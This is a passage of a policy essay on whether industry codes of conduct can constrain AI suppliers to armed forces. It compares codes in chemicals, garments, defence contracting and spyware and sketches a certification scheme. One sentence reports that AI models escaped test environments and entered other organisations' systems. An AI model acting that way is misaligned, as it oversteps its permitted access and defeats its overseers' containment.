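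A military buyer can reward the first supplier to leave the code. If five suppliers each earn $200 million a year from an army under such a code, the army could offer the whole $1 billion to the first company that drops the limits. That company would gain $800 million a year, and the other four would lose everything they were earning from the army. To keep a member that trusts its rivals to stay, the code would need to make leaving cost more than $800 million a year. A member that expects a rival to leave would earn nothing by staying, so leaving would have to cost it more than $1 billion a year. Expulsion from a body like the Association would cost a company far less.

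Members could promise not to take over the work of a company that the military had expelled for following the code. This would address the problem directly, but an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer could expose them to antitrust claims. Nothing like this happened in February, and OpenAI took the work. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in their personal capacities.

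Even if all the signatories kept to their limits, the army could run a model with published weights, hire a new company that had never signed, or build its own system. These alternatives might be worse than the best commercial models, but a somewhat worse model may be good enough for sorting drone footage or compiling files on citizens.

Signing a code would also have exposed companies to the penalty that Anthropic suffered. Nothing in the D.C. majority's reasoning confines it to one company, or to limits that a company wrote for itself. In his memo, Michael objected to terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law", and a limit in an industry code does that as much as a company's own. A signatory could have said that it was following a common standard and not attacking the government, which might have spared it some of the anger. But this might also have weakened its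 case in court, since Lin's First Amendment ruling rested on Anthropic's public criticism. A company that quietly cited a clause in a code and declined to sign the contract would more closely fit the D.C. majority's description of a supplier excluded for refusing an essential term.

Design-stage rules like those Lubin proposes could be even riskier. A developer that followed one might train its model to refuse to pick human targets on its own. The D.C. majority's reading of "manipulate" covers a company that shapes a model's behaviour to deny the Pentagon a function, even if the company's motives are good. Training a model to refuse fits that description better than Anthropic's two contract clauses did, because the clauses could not stop the model from doing anything.

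Under a code, Hegseth could have avoided penalising every signatory by designating one member and offering the others contracts if they left. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and making an example of one company works by frightening the others. Hegseth could also still have threatened to use the Defense Production Act. That threat would have been more credible against a united industry, because the Pentagon would have had no other suppliers.

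A code would most likely have made the limits harder for the Pentagon to reject, but would not have protected suppliers that kept them. It could have delayed the Pentagon, and it might have made the argument public before the military depended on the models. But the first rival signed within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, so a code that members could leave freely would probably not have lasted long. To last, it would have needed either an exit penalty close to the value of the contracts or a law that set the same limits for every supplier.

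## Codes in other industries that failed to change behavior, and some that did

American chemical makers have had a code without serious exit penalties since 1989. Their plants must report their emissions, so economists can check whether the code reduced pollution. Nobody has comparable data on the conduct of security guards.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. In a National Academies chapter on trade associations' environmental codes, Nash finds that such codes appear only in industries that the public and the government distrust. The chemical makers' association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

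The program listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on emissions. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the demand for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

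King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, scored the plant by how much more or less it emitted than predicted, and averaged the plant scores to rate each company.

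Companies that joined were dirtier for their type than those that stayed out. If cleaner companies had been the ones to join, the code could have looked effective without changing their behavior. King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies had more to gain from joining, because after an accident a member could claim to have followed accepted practice.

Members then improved no faster than non-members. In some comparisons they improved more slowly, but that difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. It is therefore safer to conclude that the code had no visible benefit than that it did harm.

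Members cut their toxic emissions no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry began cutting theirs faster, perhaps because campaigners had turned their attention to companies outside the code. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could still have presented the decline as the code's achievement.

The code may have done more for safety than for emissions. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants seem to have had fewer accidents than comparable plants, though estimates of the difference vary more than fourfold depending on the statistical method. That would make sense, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while emissions mostly harm other people.

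From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify each member's management system, at headquarters and at a sample of plants. Security companies buy a similar certification, so the requirement is a good test of what such certification adds. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare changes in emissions at members' plants and other plants once certification began, and found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant change in their frequency or severity.

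Both studies could have missed a small effect, and they are not fully independent, because two of the economists worked on both. Certification may also have come too late to matter, since about three-quarters of the code's requirements were already law by 2002. Still, if outside audits of management systems made a large difference, these studies should have found it.

King has been more positive about Responsible Care. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he says that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped the program "achieve its promise". The later results on emissions and accidents do little to support that claim.

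American nuclear operators did better with their own industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no comparable regulator to turn to, and antitrust law limited the penalties it could impose itself. The institute also oversaw fewer companies, and they competed less with one another.

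### A certificate in Karachi

The labour standard SA8000 requires "a safe and healthy workplace environment", so its rules covered the relevant conduct at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi. The factory received an SA8000 certificate on 20 August 2012. Three weeks later it burned down, and more than 250 workers died.

*Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* draws on the official inquiry, though its publisher, Clean Clothes Campaign, also campaigned for the victims. The building had no fire alarms, an illegal wooden mezzanine that burned quickly, and grids over the windows. Both exits on the second floor were permanently locked, which an auditor without special training could have discovered by trying the doors.

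Social Accountability International (SAI), which created the standard, does not inspect factories. A related organisation accredits certification bodies, including the Italian company RINA, which issued the certificate without ever visiting the factory. RINA had subcontracted the audit to a firm that the accreditor had not approved and that was known for passing an unusually large share of Pakistani factories. Survivors said they had been ordered to lie to auditors under threat of losing their jobs.

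After the fire, RINA blamed the government for not following up on inspections. SAI and the accreditor said RINA alone was responsible for decisions at the factory, and later banned subcontracted audits in Pakistan. RINA stood by its audit and said photographs showed emergency exits.

In 2018 victims' families and campaigners complained to the Italian office that promotes the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD, RINA said it had followed the accreditation rules, and it took part in mediation but then refused to sign the settlement. The office's final statement (Italian National Contact Point, *Italy*, 2020) recommended that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture" without admitting liability. RINA would not let the office publish the mediator's report. In June 2021 it published a response saying it was committed to acting on the recommendations (RINA, 2021).

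The German discount retailer KiK, the factory's main customer, compensated the families. It paid $1 million at first and agreed in 2016, after a four-year campaign, to pay $5.15 million more. By 2018, nobody involved in producing the certificate had paid anything.

The disaster shows how a chain of certifiers can divide responsibility until nobody bears it, and private security certification has a similar chain. A single case is weak evidence of how often SA8000 audits fail.

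### What the Bangladesh Accord did differently

Seven months after the Karachi fire, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Many clothing brands responded by signing a contract with two global union federations rather than buying more audits.

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) required each brand to make its suppliers accept safety inspections and carry out repairs at factories producing at least about 65 percent of its Bangladeshi goods. Signing was voluntary, but unions could enforce the commitments of brands that signed. Under the disputes clause, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, a committee decided a dispute within 21 days, either side could then take it to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

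The unions used the clause against two brands in 2016. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the tribunal agreed to hear the claims, and both brands settled before the hearing. IndustriALL, one of the two federations, had argued that a brand failed to make its factories fix hazards in time. That brand paid $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,000 each, and $300,000 to a fund for workers. The settlement keeps the brand's name secret, so its reputation suffered little. The tribunal never ruled on whether either brand had broken the Accord. Still, a company paid to settle a claim that it had broken a voluntary promise, and the Geneva association cannot demand such a payment from anyone.

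By November 2017 factories had completed 80 percent of the repairs, and 94.8 percent had removed lockable exits, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*. The RMG Sustainability Council (2026), a body in Bangladesh, has since taken over the inspections. Its June 2026 figures list 156,325 safety problems at 1,773 factories, 81 percent of them verified as corrected. Nearly 30,000 are not yet verified as corrected, but inspectors keep adding new problems, and they found more than a third of the total after the initial inspections.

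In *Binding Power*, Anner (2018) attributes the Accord's success to its legal force, the real power it gives workers' representatives, and brands' duty to stop buying from unsafe factories. A factory owner who ignored the inspectors could therefore lose many customers at once. The current Bangladesh agreement (International Accord, 2023) also requires brands to ensure that workers keep their jobs and regular income while a factory is closed for repairs. Without that rule, workers would have a good reason not to report hazards such as a cracked wall.

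These figures have no comparison group, and some owners would have repaired their buildings anyway after Rana Plaza. *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau 2024) provides better evidence that buyers can change suppliers' behavior. It covers 84 Bangladeshi factories and 29 clothing buyers from the Alliance, a rival to the Accord. The buyers enforced a law on workplace safety committees at half the factories, chosen at random. Columbia Business School's *Improving Workplace Safety* reports that the share of committees that had ever assessed risks rose from about 15 to nearly 60 percent.

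Safety itself improved only slightly. Poorly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied. So pressure from a buyer works better on suppliers that can already do what it asks.

The response to Rana Plaza may also have had drawbacks. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, by Bossavie, Cho and Heath, estimates the combined effect of everything that followed the collapse, including a higher minimum wage. Working conditions improved, but women's wages later fell.

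The binding model has spread. By September 2026, 300 brands had signed the wider International Accord, more than had signed any earlier version. Pakistan has had its own version since 2023, and IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026) reports that more than 100 brands had re-signed it by February. A factory like Ali Enterprises that supplied one of these brands would now face independent inspectors and a deadline for unlocking its doors.

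This model is hard to apply to AI suppliers because the companies that bound themselves in Bangladesh were the factories' customers. They had shoppers to worry about, and the repairs took place in other companies' factories. The military equivalent would be an army that let an outside body take it to arbitration over how it used its software.

### The arms makers' code of 1986

After a run of scandals over inflated bills, a presidential commission led by David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard, urged American arms makers to govern themselves better. In 1986 a group of large contractors set up the Defense Industry Initiative, and thirty-two had signed its code by that summer. They promised to adopt written codes of ethics, train their staff, let employees report wrongdoing without fear of retaliation, disclose violations to the government, share good practices and answer publicly for their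 progress.

It is hard to say whether misconduct fell, because the number of known scandals depends mostly on how hard investigators look. In 1988 the FBI revealed Operation Ill Wind, an investigation into bribery and leaked bidding information that led to more than 60 convictions. Much of that conduct predated the code or overlapped with its first months, so it is weak evidence about the code's effect. Later cases count more against the code. Boeing, a longstanding member, hired an Air Force official who had favoured it in contract decisions, and in 2006 it paid $615 million to settle claims over the hiring and over its possession of a rival's documents.

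The promise to disclose violations gives better evidence, because the government knows how many disclosures it receives. The Pentagon had invited voluntary disclosures since 1986 and offered more lenient treatment in return. In 2007 the Justice Department said few companies had come forward, and asked for a rule requiring disclosure. From December 2008 contractors had to disclose credible evidence of certain crimes and of false claims, or risk losing the right to bid. Larger contracts also required the contractor to have a code of ethics.

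The initiative probably helped to spread hotlines and ethics officers through the industry, but many companies did not report themselves until the law required it. The government was also pushing in the same direction throughout, because the Pentagon was being overcharged and wanted it to stop.

### Spyware and its customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments a program called Pegasus that takes over a phone and copies what is on it. In September 2019 the company adopted a human rights policy based on the UN's principles for business. It promised to vet customers, require them by contract to use its products only against serious crime and terrorism, investigate reports of misuse, and cut off customers who broke the rules.

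In a 2021 report, NSO claimed to have turned down more than $300 million of business on human rights grounds and to have dropped five customers since 2016, losing more than $100 million. If those figures are right, NSO's own rules constrained it more than the Geneva code is known to have constrained any security company. However, NSO named none of the customers, and no outsider could check the amounts.

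Some customers did not change their behavior. In January 2022 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and the campaign group Access Now reported traces of Pegasus on the phones of 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador. The infections dated from July 2020 to November 2021, well after NSO adopted its policy. El Salvador's government denied being a customer.

NSO said it could not see whom its customers were targeting and had to ask them for records after someone complained. An AI supplier whose model runs on a classified network is in a similar position, and it also lacks the kind of evidence that spyware leaves on a victim's phone.

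NSO's heaviest penalties came from outside its policy. In November 2021, the US government put the company on a trade blacklist over what its customers had done, restricting its access to American technology. WhatsApp sued over an attack on about 1,400 of its users and won about $168 million from a California jury in 2025. The judge later reduced this to roughly $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. Less than five years after the blacklisting, the US government excluded Anthropic because the company limited what its customer could do.

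Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on rules for the trade in hacking tools. In Paris in April 2025, more than twenty governments backed the resulting code of practice for states. They promised to control the trade and use such tools responsibly, but the code is not legally binding. Israel, which licenses NSO's exports, was not among the first supporters. The governments left standards for the companies to a later stage, much as the Montreux Document for states came before the private security code.

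### Companies that may not tell their assessors

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Yahoo had given Chinese authorities data that helped them imprison a journalist. Member companies promise to check that a government's demand for data is lawful, to read it narrowly and to challenge it where they can. Every few years, assessors review the companies' procedures and a selection of cases. The initiative's board then decides whether each company is making a good-faith effort.

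In January 2014 the board announced that all three founders had passed the first full round of assessments. By then Edward Snowden's leaks had revealed secret American surveillance programmes that used these companies' data. The law barred the companies from showing their assessors national security orders, and the initiative acknowledged this gap. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had resigned from the initiative in October 2013 because the companies' representatives were not free to tell it what they knew.

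The assessments were still useful for the many ordinary police demands. Membership also gave companies and campaigners a forum to press together for more openness. Several members sued for the right to publish figures on secret orders, and in January 2014 the government let them report the numbers in broad ranges. This gain was modest, and it depended on companies that held the records themselves and wanted to publish more. A developer without access to an army's network would not have such figures.

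### What separates the cases

MSI Integrity, a group that grew out of a Harvard Law School clinic, spent a decade studying 40 codes and standards that companies run jointly with outsiders. Its 2020 review, *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, concluded that these schemes can be useful for learning and building trust, but do not reliably hold companies to account, protect people from abuse or get them a remedy. The review examined how the schemes were designed and run, and did not compare members with similar non-members. King and Lenox made that comparison for one scheme, and their result is consistent with the review's conclusion.

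Measured against the five premises, the cases look like this:

| Case | Rules cover the conduct | Breaches come to light | Complaints are heard | A breach or exit costs something | The buyer insists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Partly: no emission limits | Self-graded, then audits of procedures | Unclear | Hardly: no expulsions in its first decade | Little sign of it | No visible effect on emissions; accidents disputed |
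| SA8000 at Ali Enterprises | Yes | No | No: workers feared dismissal | Not for the certifiers | Not effectively | More than 250 deaths |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: arbitration, lost orders | Yes: buyers signed it | 81 percent of hazards corrected |
| Defense Industry Initiative | Yes, for fraud | Partly: few disclosures | From employees | Mainly through the law | Yes: it was the victim | Unknown |
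| NSO Group's policy | Yes, on paper | Mostly by outsiders | By the company itself | Mainly through courts and sanctions | No: customers committed the abuses | Abuses continued |
| Global Network Initiative | Partly | Not for secret orders | Weakly | Mostly reputation | No: states want secrecy | Unknown for secret orders |

The Accord is the only code that meets all five, and one success is too little evidence for a general rule. It also had unusual advantages, since fire doors are easy to inspect and the brands could pass much of the cost of repairs to their suppliers. NSO's policy had good rules but failed when customers wanted to break them.

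*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants that had committed to finding and reporting their own violations were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. Those with poor records were less likely to follow through, which is discouraging if a code is meant to reform the worst companies.

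Short and Toffel also found that plants followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions, which complicates the case for tough penalties. They think such a threat can crowd out a company's own wish to comply. A regulator would therefore do well to inspect often and avoid using threats to extract commitments. But frequent inspection requires a state that wants the rules kept, as the American government did with air pollution, and the state that could inspect military AI firms is also their customer.

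## What a code for military AI suppliers would need

Six American AI companies already have a shared code of sorts. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a short set of safety promises with President Trump at the White House. It is titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but many reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new term for AI.

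### What the six companies signed

As Mascellino explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models (the most capable ones) should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
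2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and oversees the response.

The point about hacking followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta escaped their test environments and, in some cases, entered other organisations' systems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says that laws may eventually follow.

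Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which in practice means that nobody can enforce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. No association can expel a company, and outsiders have no procedure for complaints. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the text makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely".

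The outside audit is the most promising of the four points, but it is unfinished. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the pact names no auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the pact doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could have its controls assessed by the same firm that designed them, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that without rules, careless auditors will undercut careful ones.

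Both writers would gain from rules that favour established audit firms, and Desai's company issued Anthropic's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, but they are still right about the gap. Desai wants minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on quality. None of those measures would stop a developer from choosing and paying its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat.

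The four points, including the promise about hacking, do not cover what armies do with a model. If a model breaks into a hospital's network during a test, the developer's controls have failed, but if an officer orders it to break into a network, the access is intended. A developer that sells to the Pentagon should still test its models under the first point, which helps soldiers as much as anyone. But it can't monitor a model on a classified network it can't see.

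The pact also misses many suppliers. Of the eight companies the War Department admitted to its classified networks in May 2026, the pact covers four: Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and SpaceX, through xAI. The other four, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, did not sign, and neither did Palantir or Anduril.

### A code for armies, and more principles for companies

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's draft *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* covers what armies develop and deploy, so a company could not satisfy it by passing an audit. The draft came out of two years of talks among Chinese, American and other experts, including former military and intelligence officials. They looked for limits on weapons and related systems that the most advanced military powers might accept before such systems became too common to restrict. The draft is closer to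 the Montreux Document than to the private security code, but a supplier code could borrow its limits if states ever agreed to them.

Companies continue to sign statements of principle. LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft were among the signatories of ten "Dumfries House Principles", which took two months to negotiate. The oversight body for private security took almost three years to set up after companies had agreed on the rules.

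No government or industry body appears to have proposed a scheme to certify that companies supplying AI to armed forces comply with limits on its military use. Lubin's plan to extend the private security code comes closest, but it is mainly about which companies and duties to cover. A working scheme would also need inspectors, funding and penalties.

### A stronger design

The design below is based on what worked best in other industries. It assumes that a group of suppliers and at least one army want it to work.

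Before a sale, a supplier would test each product for the specific military use it is being sold for, against a maximum error rate that an independent laboratory helps to set. It would build logging into the product and tell the buyer what data the model learned from, how it fails and which requests it will refuse. Disclosing refusals would address the Pentagon's fair concern that a model might refuse an order without warning. Such disclosure may not protect the supplier in American courts, since the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion even though the company had stated its limits openly.

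The sales contract would list the permitted uses and expressly exclude a few others, such as strikes that no human has approved. A phrase like "any lawful use" would not be enough. The supplier would have to extend the same terms to every company whose model or software is part of the product, so that developers could no longer avoid them by selling through a defence contractor.

After delivery, the supplier would report failures it learns of, retest the product after every significant change and let staff take concerns to a cleared inspector. If inspectors confirmed serious misuse, the supplier would refuse to renew the contract or deliver the next version. It would not switch the product off remotely, because armies would have a good reason to reject a code that allowed this.

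The overseeing body would assign auditors and pay them from a pool that all members fund. A second team would repeat a random share of the tests. Annual audits would be too slow for models that change every few months. Desai describes a new American scheme that retests AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) every quarter, which suggests that auditors can work faster.

The body's board would need a different voting rule from the Association's, where three industry directors can block a penalty. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter written mainly with climate standards in mind, asks that no single interest dominate such a body and that companies have no say in choosing the other groups' representatives. These limits should also apply to armies, and a defence ministry that buys a product should not vote on whether its supplier broke the rules.

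Cleared inspectors would read the logs inside the buyer's network. The United States already runs a related confidential programme, in which the government reviews frontier models under a voluntary framework that ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump in September to publish. So secrecy need not prevent government reviewers from examining a model, but outsiders may learn nothing from the review unless the rules require some publication.

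Each member would pay a deposit from which the body could take fines, and would accept binding arbitration, as clothing brands did in Bangladesh. The body would publish every penalty with the company's name and the reason. A member that resigned would stay bound by the code for two years. But a deposit large enough to make the biggest suppliers comply might have to approach the value of their military contracts, and few would join on those terms.

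Finally, the buyer's contracts would require the supplier to hold a valid certificate for the specific product and uses throughout the contract. A certificate for another of the supplier's products would not count. The contracts would also give the inspectors access.

### One supplier, from application to complaint

Fenwright is a fictional company of 150 people. Its software searches drone footage for military vehicles and proposes them to an officer as targets. A medium-sized European army wants to buy the software.

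Fenwright applies for certification, pays its deposit and opens its files. The overseeing body assigns an auditor, who runs Fenwright's software on 10,000 publicly available images of civilian vehicles. The software wrongly flags 30 of them as military, or 3 in every 1,000. The code allows up to 5 in every 1,000, so the software passes.

The auditor then asks the army for footage from its own drones, much of it hazy. The software wrongly flags 110 of 10,000 civilian vehicles from this footage, or 11 in every 1,000. Fenwright can fix this by raising the confidence score at which the software flags a vehicle from 65 to 80 percent. The error rate drops to 5 in 1,000, but the army has to accept software that finds 86 percent of the real military vehicles instead of 92 percent.

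Even with the certified version, an officer needs to check each proposed target carefully. Suppose the drones film 2,000 civilian vehicles and 50 military ones each day. The software flags 10 of the civilian vehicles and 43 of the military ones, so nearly one proposed target in five is a civilian vehicle. At the old setting it would have been about one in three. The code therefore also needs a rule on human approval, and logs that show how long the officer looked at each target.

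The army buys the software with the full contract clause. The software proposes about 4,800 targets a quarter, and inspectors check a random 200. If officers have approved 2 percent of the proposals without opening the footage, the sample has about a 98 percent chance of including at least one such case. If they did so in only five of the 4,800 cases, the inspectors have about a one in five chance of finding any. Rare disasters usually come to light through a complaint rather than through sampling.

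A woman complains that a strike killed her brother in his delivery van. She knows the place and the date but not what software the army used, if any. The inspectors search the logs and find that Fenwright's software flagged the van with a confidence score of 71 percent, and that the officer approved the strike after four seconds. The score was below the certified threshold, but two weeks earlier a Fenwright engineer had lowered the threshold to 65 percent at the unit's request, and nobody had retested the product.

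Fenwright has broken the code by changing the product without retesting it. The body fines it, publishes the finding, suspends the certificate until the software passes again, and pays the family from a fund supported by its fines. The body has no power over the officer, whose four seconds are for the army to judge.

The example assumes that the army cooperates throughout. The table sets out what happens if it doesn't.

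| Step | Does it need the army's consent? | If the army refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Application, deposit and review of company files | No | Nothing changes |
| Test on public images | No | Nothing changes |
| Test on the army's own footage | Yes | Nobody discovers the problem with haze |
| Contract clause and excluded uses | Yes | Fenwright must turn down the sale or leave the code |
| Logs switched on and protected from changes | Yes | There is no reliable record |
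| Quarterly inspection | Yes | Only reports from Fenwright's staff remain |
| Search of the logs after a complaint | Yes | The woman learns nothing |
| Publication of the finding | Yes, for classified details | The public gets a summary at most |
| Fine and suspension | No | The fine stands, but the army can go on using the software |

Without the army, the certificate would have covered a product set at 65 percent and tested on clear pictures. That would have been better than no test, but it would not have saved the man in the van.

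### Competition law

The code would ask rival companies to refuse the same business, and antitrust law treats such agreements with suspicion. American courts have given little weight to sellers' good motives. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule in the engineering profession's code of ethics that banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The court ruled in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, although the customer was a government and the cause had wide sympathy.

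A code for AI suppliers has a better case than either because it would not restrict prices or bids. Courts often judge product standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Testing and logging rules should pass that test because they give the buyer more information about the product. A shared ban on certain uses is riskier because it removes an option that the customer wants and rivals might otherwise compete to provide.

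Careful drafting would reduce the risk. An independent body could set the rules, and each company could decide alone whether to bid. Members should not agree to boycott a named customer, or promise not to take over a rival's contract after an army excludes that rival. Unfortunately, that promise would best protect a supplier in Anthropic's position.

The antitrust risk is lowest when the buyer asks for the certificate, because suppliers are meeting a customer's demand. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge an agreement. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement the government has approved under it. But here the government would have to approve a limit on its own armed forces.

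### Suppliers outside the code and models anyone can download

A contract clause applies to any company that wants the contract, foreign or domestic, but it has no effect where armies don't use it. A Chinese company that supplies only the Chinese army has no reason to join the code, and Western officers will ask why they should accept limits that an opponent ignores.

Whether an army would accept a rule that its opponents don't follow depends on the rule. An army that tests its software and keeps logs gives up some speed but finds out when its targeting is wrong, so it may well gain from a rule requiring this even if no opponent follows it. An army that accepts a ban on strikes without human approval could lose battles to an enemy whose drones react faster. Such limits are more plausible when opposing armies accept them together, which was the aim of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's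 talks. A ban on mass surveillance of a country's own citizens is easier to accept alone because it gives a foreign enemy little advantage.

Models that anyone can download also weaken the code. If Fenwright had built its software on one, the model's developer would have no contract with Fenwright and would not know it existed. The code could make whoever adapts a model and sells it to an army responsible for the whole product, so Fenwright would have to test the downloaded model as if it had made it. This rule would not work if the army's own programmers adapted the model, because there would be no supplier to certify.

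### Governments that decline

Some buyers will reject outside inspection on principle. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a presidential memorandum about AI in national security, authority passes from voters to the president and then down to the troops. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting their obligations. On this view, an inspector from a private association has no place in the chain of command.

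The objection is serious when applied to limits on use, since nobody elected the suppliers or the association. It is weaker when applied to inspection. An inspector who tells the public that a company skipped a test does not take any decision away from a commander, and an army with an honest chain of command would want to know. But a log of the supplier's mistakes also records officers' mistakes, which armies have obvious reasons to keep secret.

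The overseeing body could therefore offer two certificates. The basic one would cover tests, logs, incident reports and disclosure to the buyer. The full one would also cover the excluded uses and access for inspectors. A hesitant army could begin with the basic certificate, which would probably also attract more suppliers. But suppliers with the basic certificate would call themselves certified, and some buyers would never ask for more. This danger is familiar from private security, where clients and companies rarely look closely at what a certificate covers.

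### Which buyers could start

The Association had ten member governments in April 2026, and they already accept the idea of certifying military contractors. But they joined to improve the conduct of guards, and some of them, such as Panama, which has no army, hardly matter as buyers of military AI. The ministries that oversee security companies may also have little say over what an air force buys.

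A group of allied defence ministries would have more influence. They could share the cost of auditors, accept one another's test results and use the same contract clause, so a supplier would need only one certificate to sell to them all. Governments have shown some willingness to issue joint statements. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026, reproduced by Government.nl) states that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of frontier AI alone. But it is a general statement on AI safety, and a contract clause would require far more of the signatories.

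The allies would have to decide whether to certify a product or a whole company. If they certified products, an American supplier could sell them a version with logs and some uses excluded while selling the Pentagon another version for any lawful use. The supplier would join willingly, and the code would protect people wherever the allied armies operated, but it would not affect American operations.

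If certification covered whole companies, a supplier that accepted the Pentagon's terms could not qualify. Suppose it earns $800 million a year from the Pentagon and $150 million from America's allies. It would give up the allies' business, and they would lose access to its models. Certifying whole companies makes sense only if the allies can do without American suppliers or buy enough to outbid the Pentagon. It is better to start by certifying products, provided each certificate states plainly which army and which version it covers. Allied officers who share a network with American forces would also need to know which version they were looking at.

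### Limits in law

Legislation has one clear advantage over any supplier code, because it can bind the army. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the 2027 defense authorization act, the yearly bill that sets Pentagon policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to let human operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would test the systems against adversaries that adapt, and a new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The rules would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

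The draft would therefore require several things that can be obtained under the model code only with the army's consent. If Fenwright's customer had been the Pentagon, the law would have required records of why the software picked out the van, but an outside inspector with a security clearance would still have needed permission to read them.

The draft is otherwise modest. It largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never been clearly defined, though the draft lists features that give it some content. The text follows a bill by two senior Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI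 from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. The Pentagon office that would oversee the testing faces a two-thirds cut in its proposed budget.

The draft would not have written Anthropic's two limits into law. It requires human control over autonomous weapons without banning them, and it offers little protection against surveillance. But the committee's Republican majority accepted it just months after Hegseth had punished a supplier for asking for stricter limits, which suggests that some limits on military AI have support in both parties.

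The rules are still far from becoming law. The House committee approved its own bill in early June after debates about the Iran war and other disputes, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong limits in the final act. The Senate's provisions would have to survive negotiations with the House and then get past a president who opposes new federal rules for AI developers. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and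 the Pentagon, which could strengthen lawmakers' interest in such rules or stop them from passing.

### Whether a code speeds up the law or delays it

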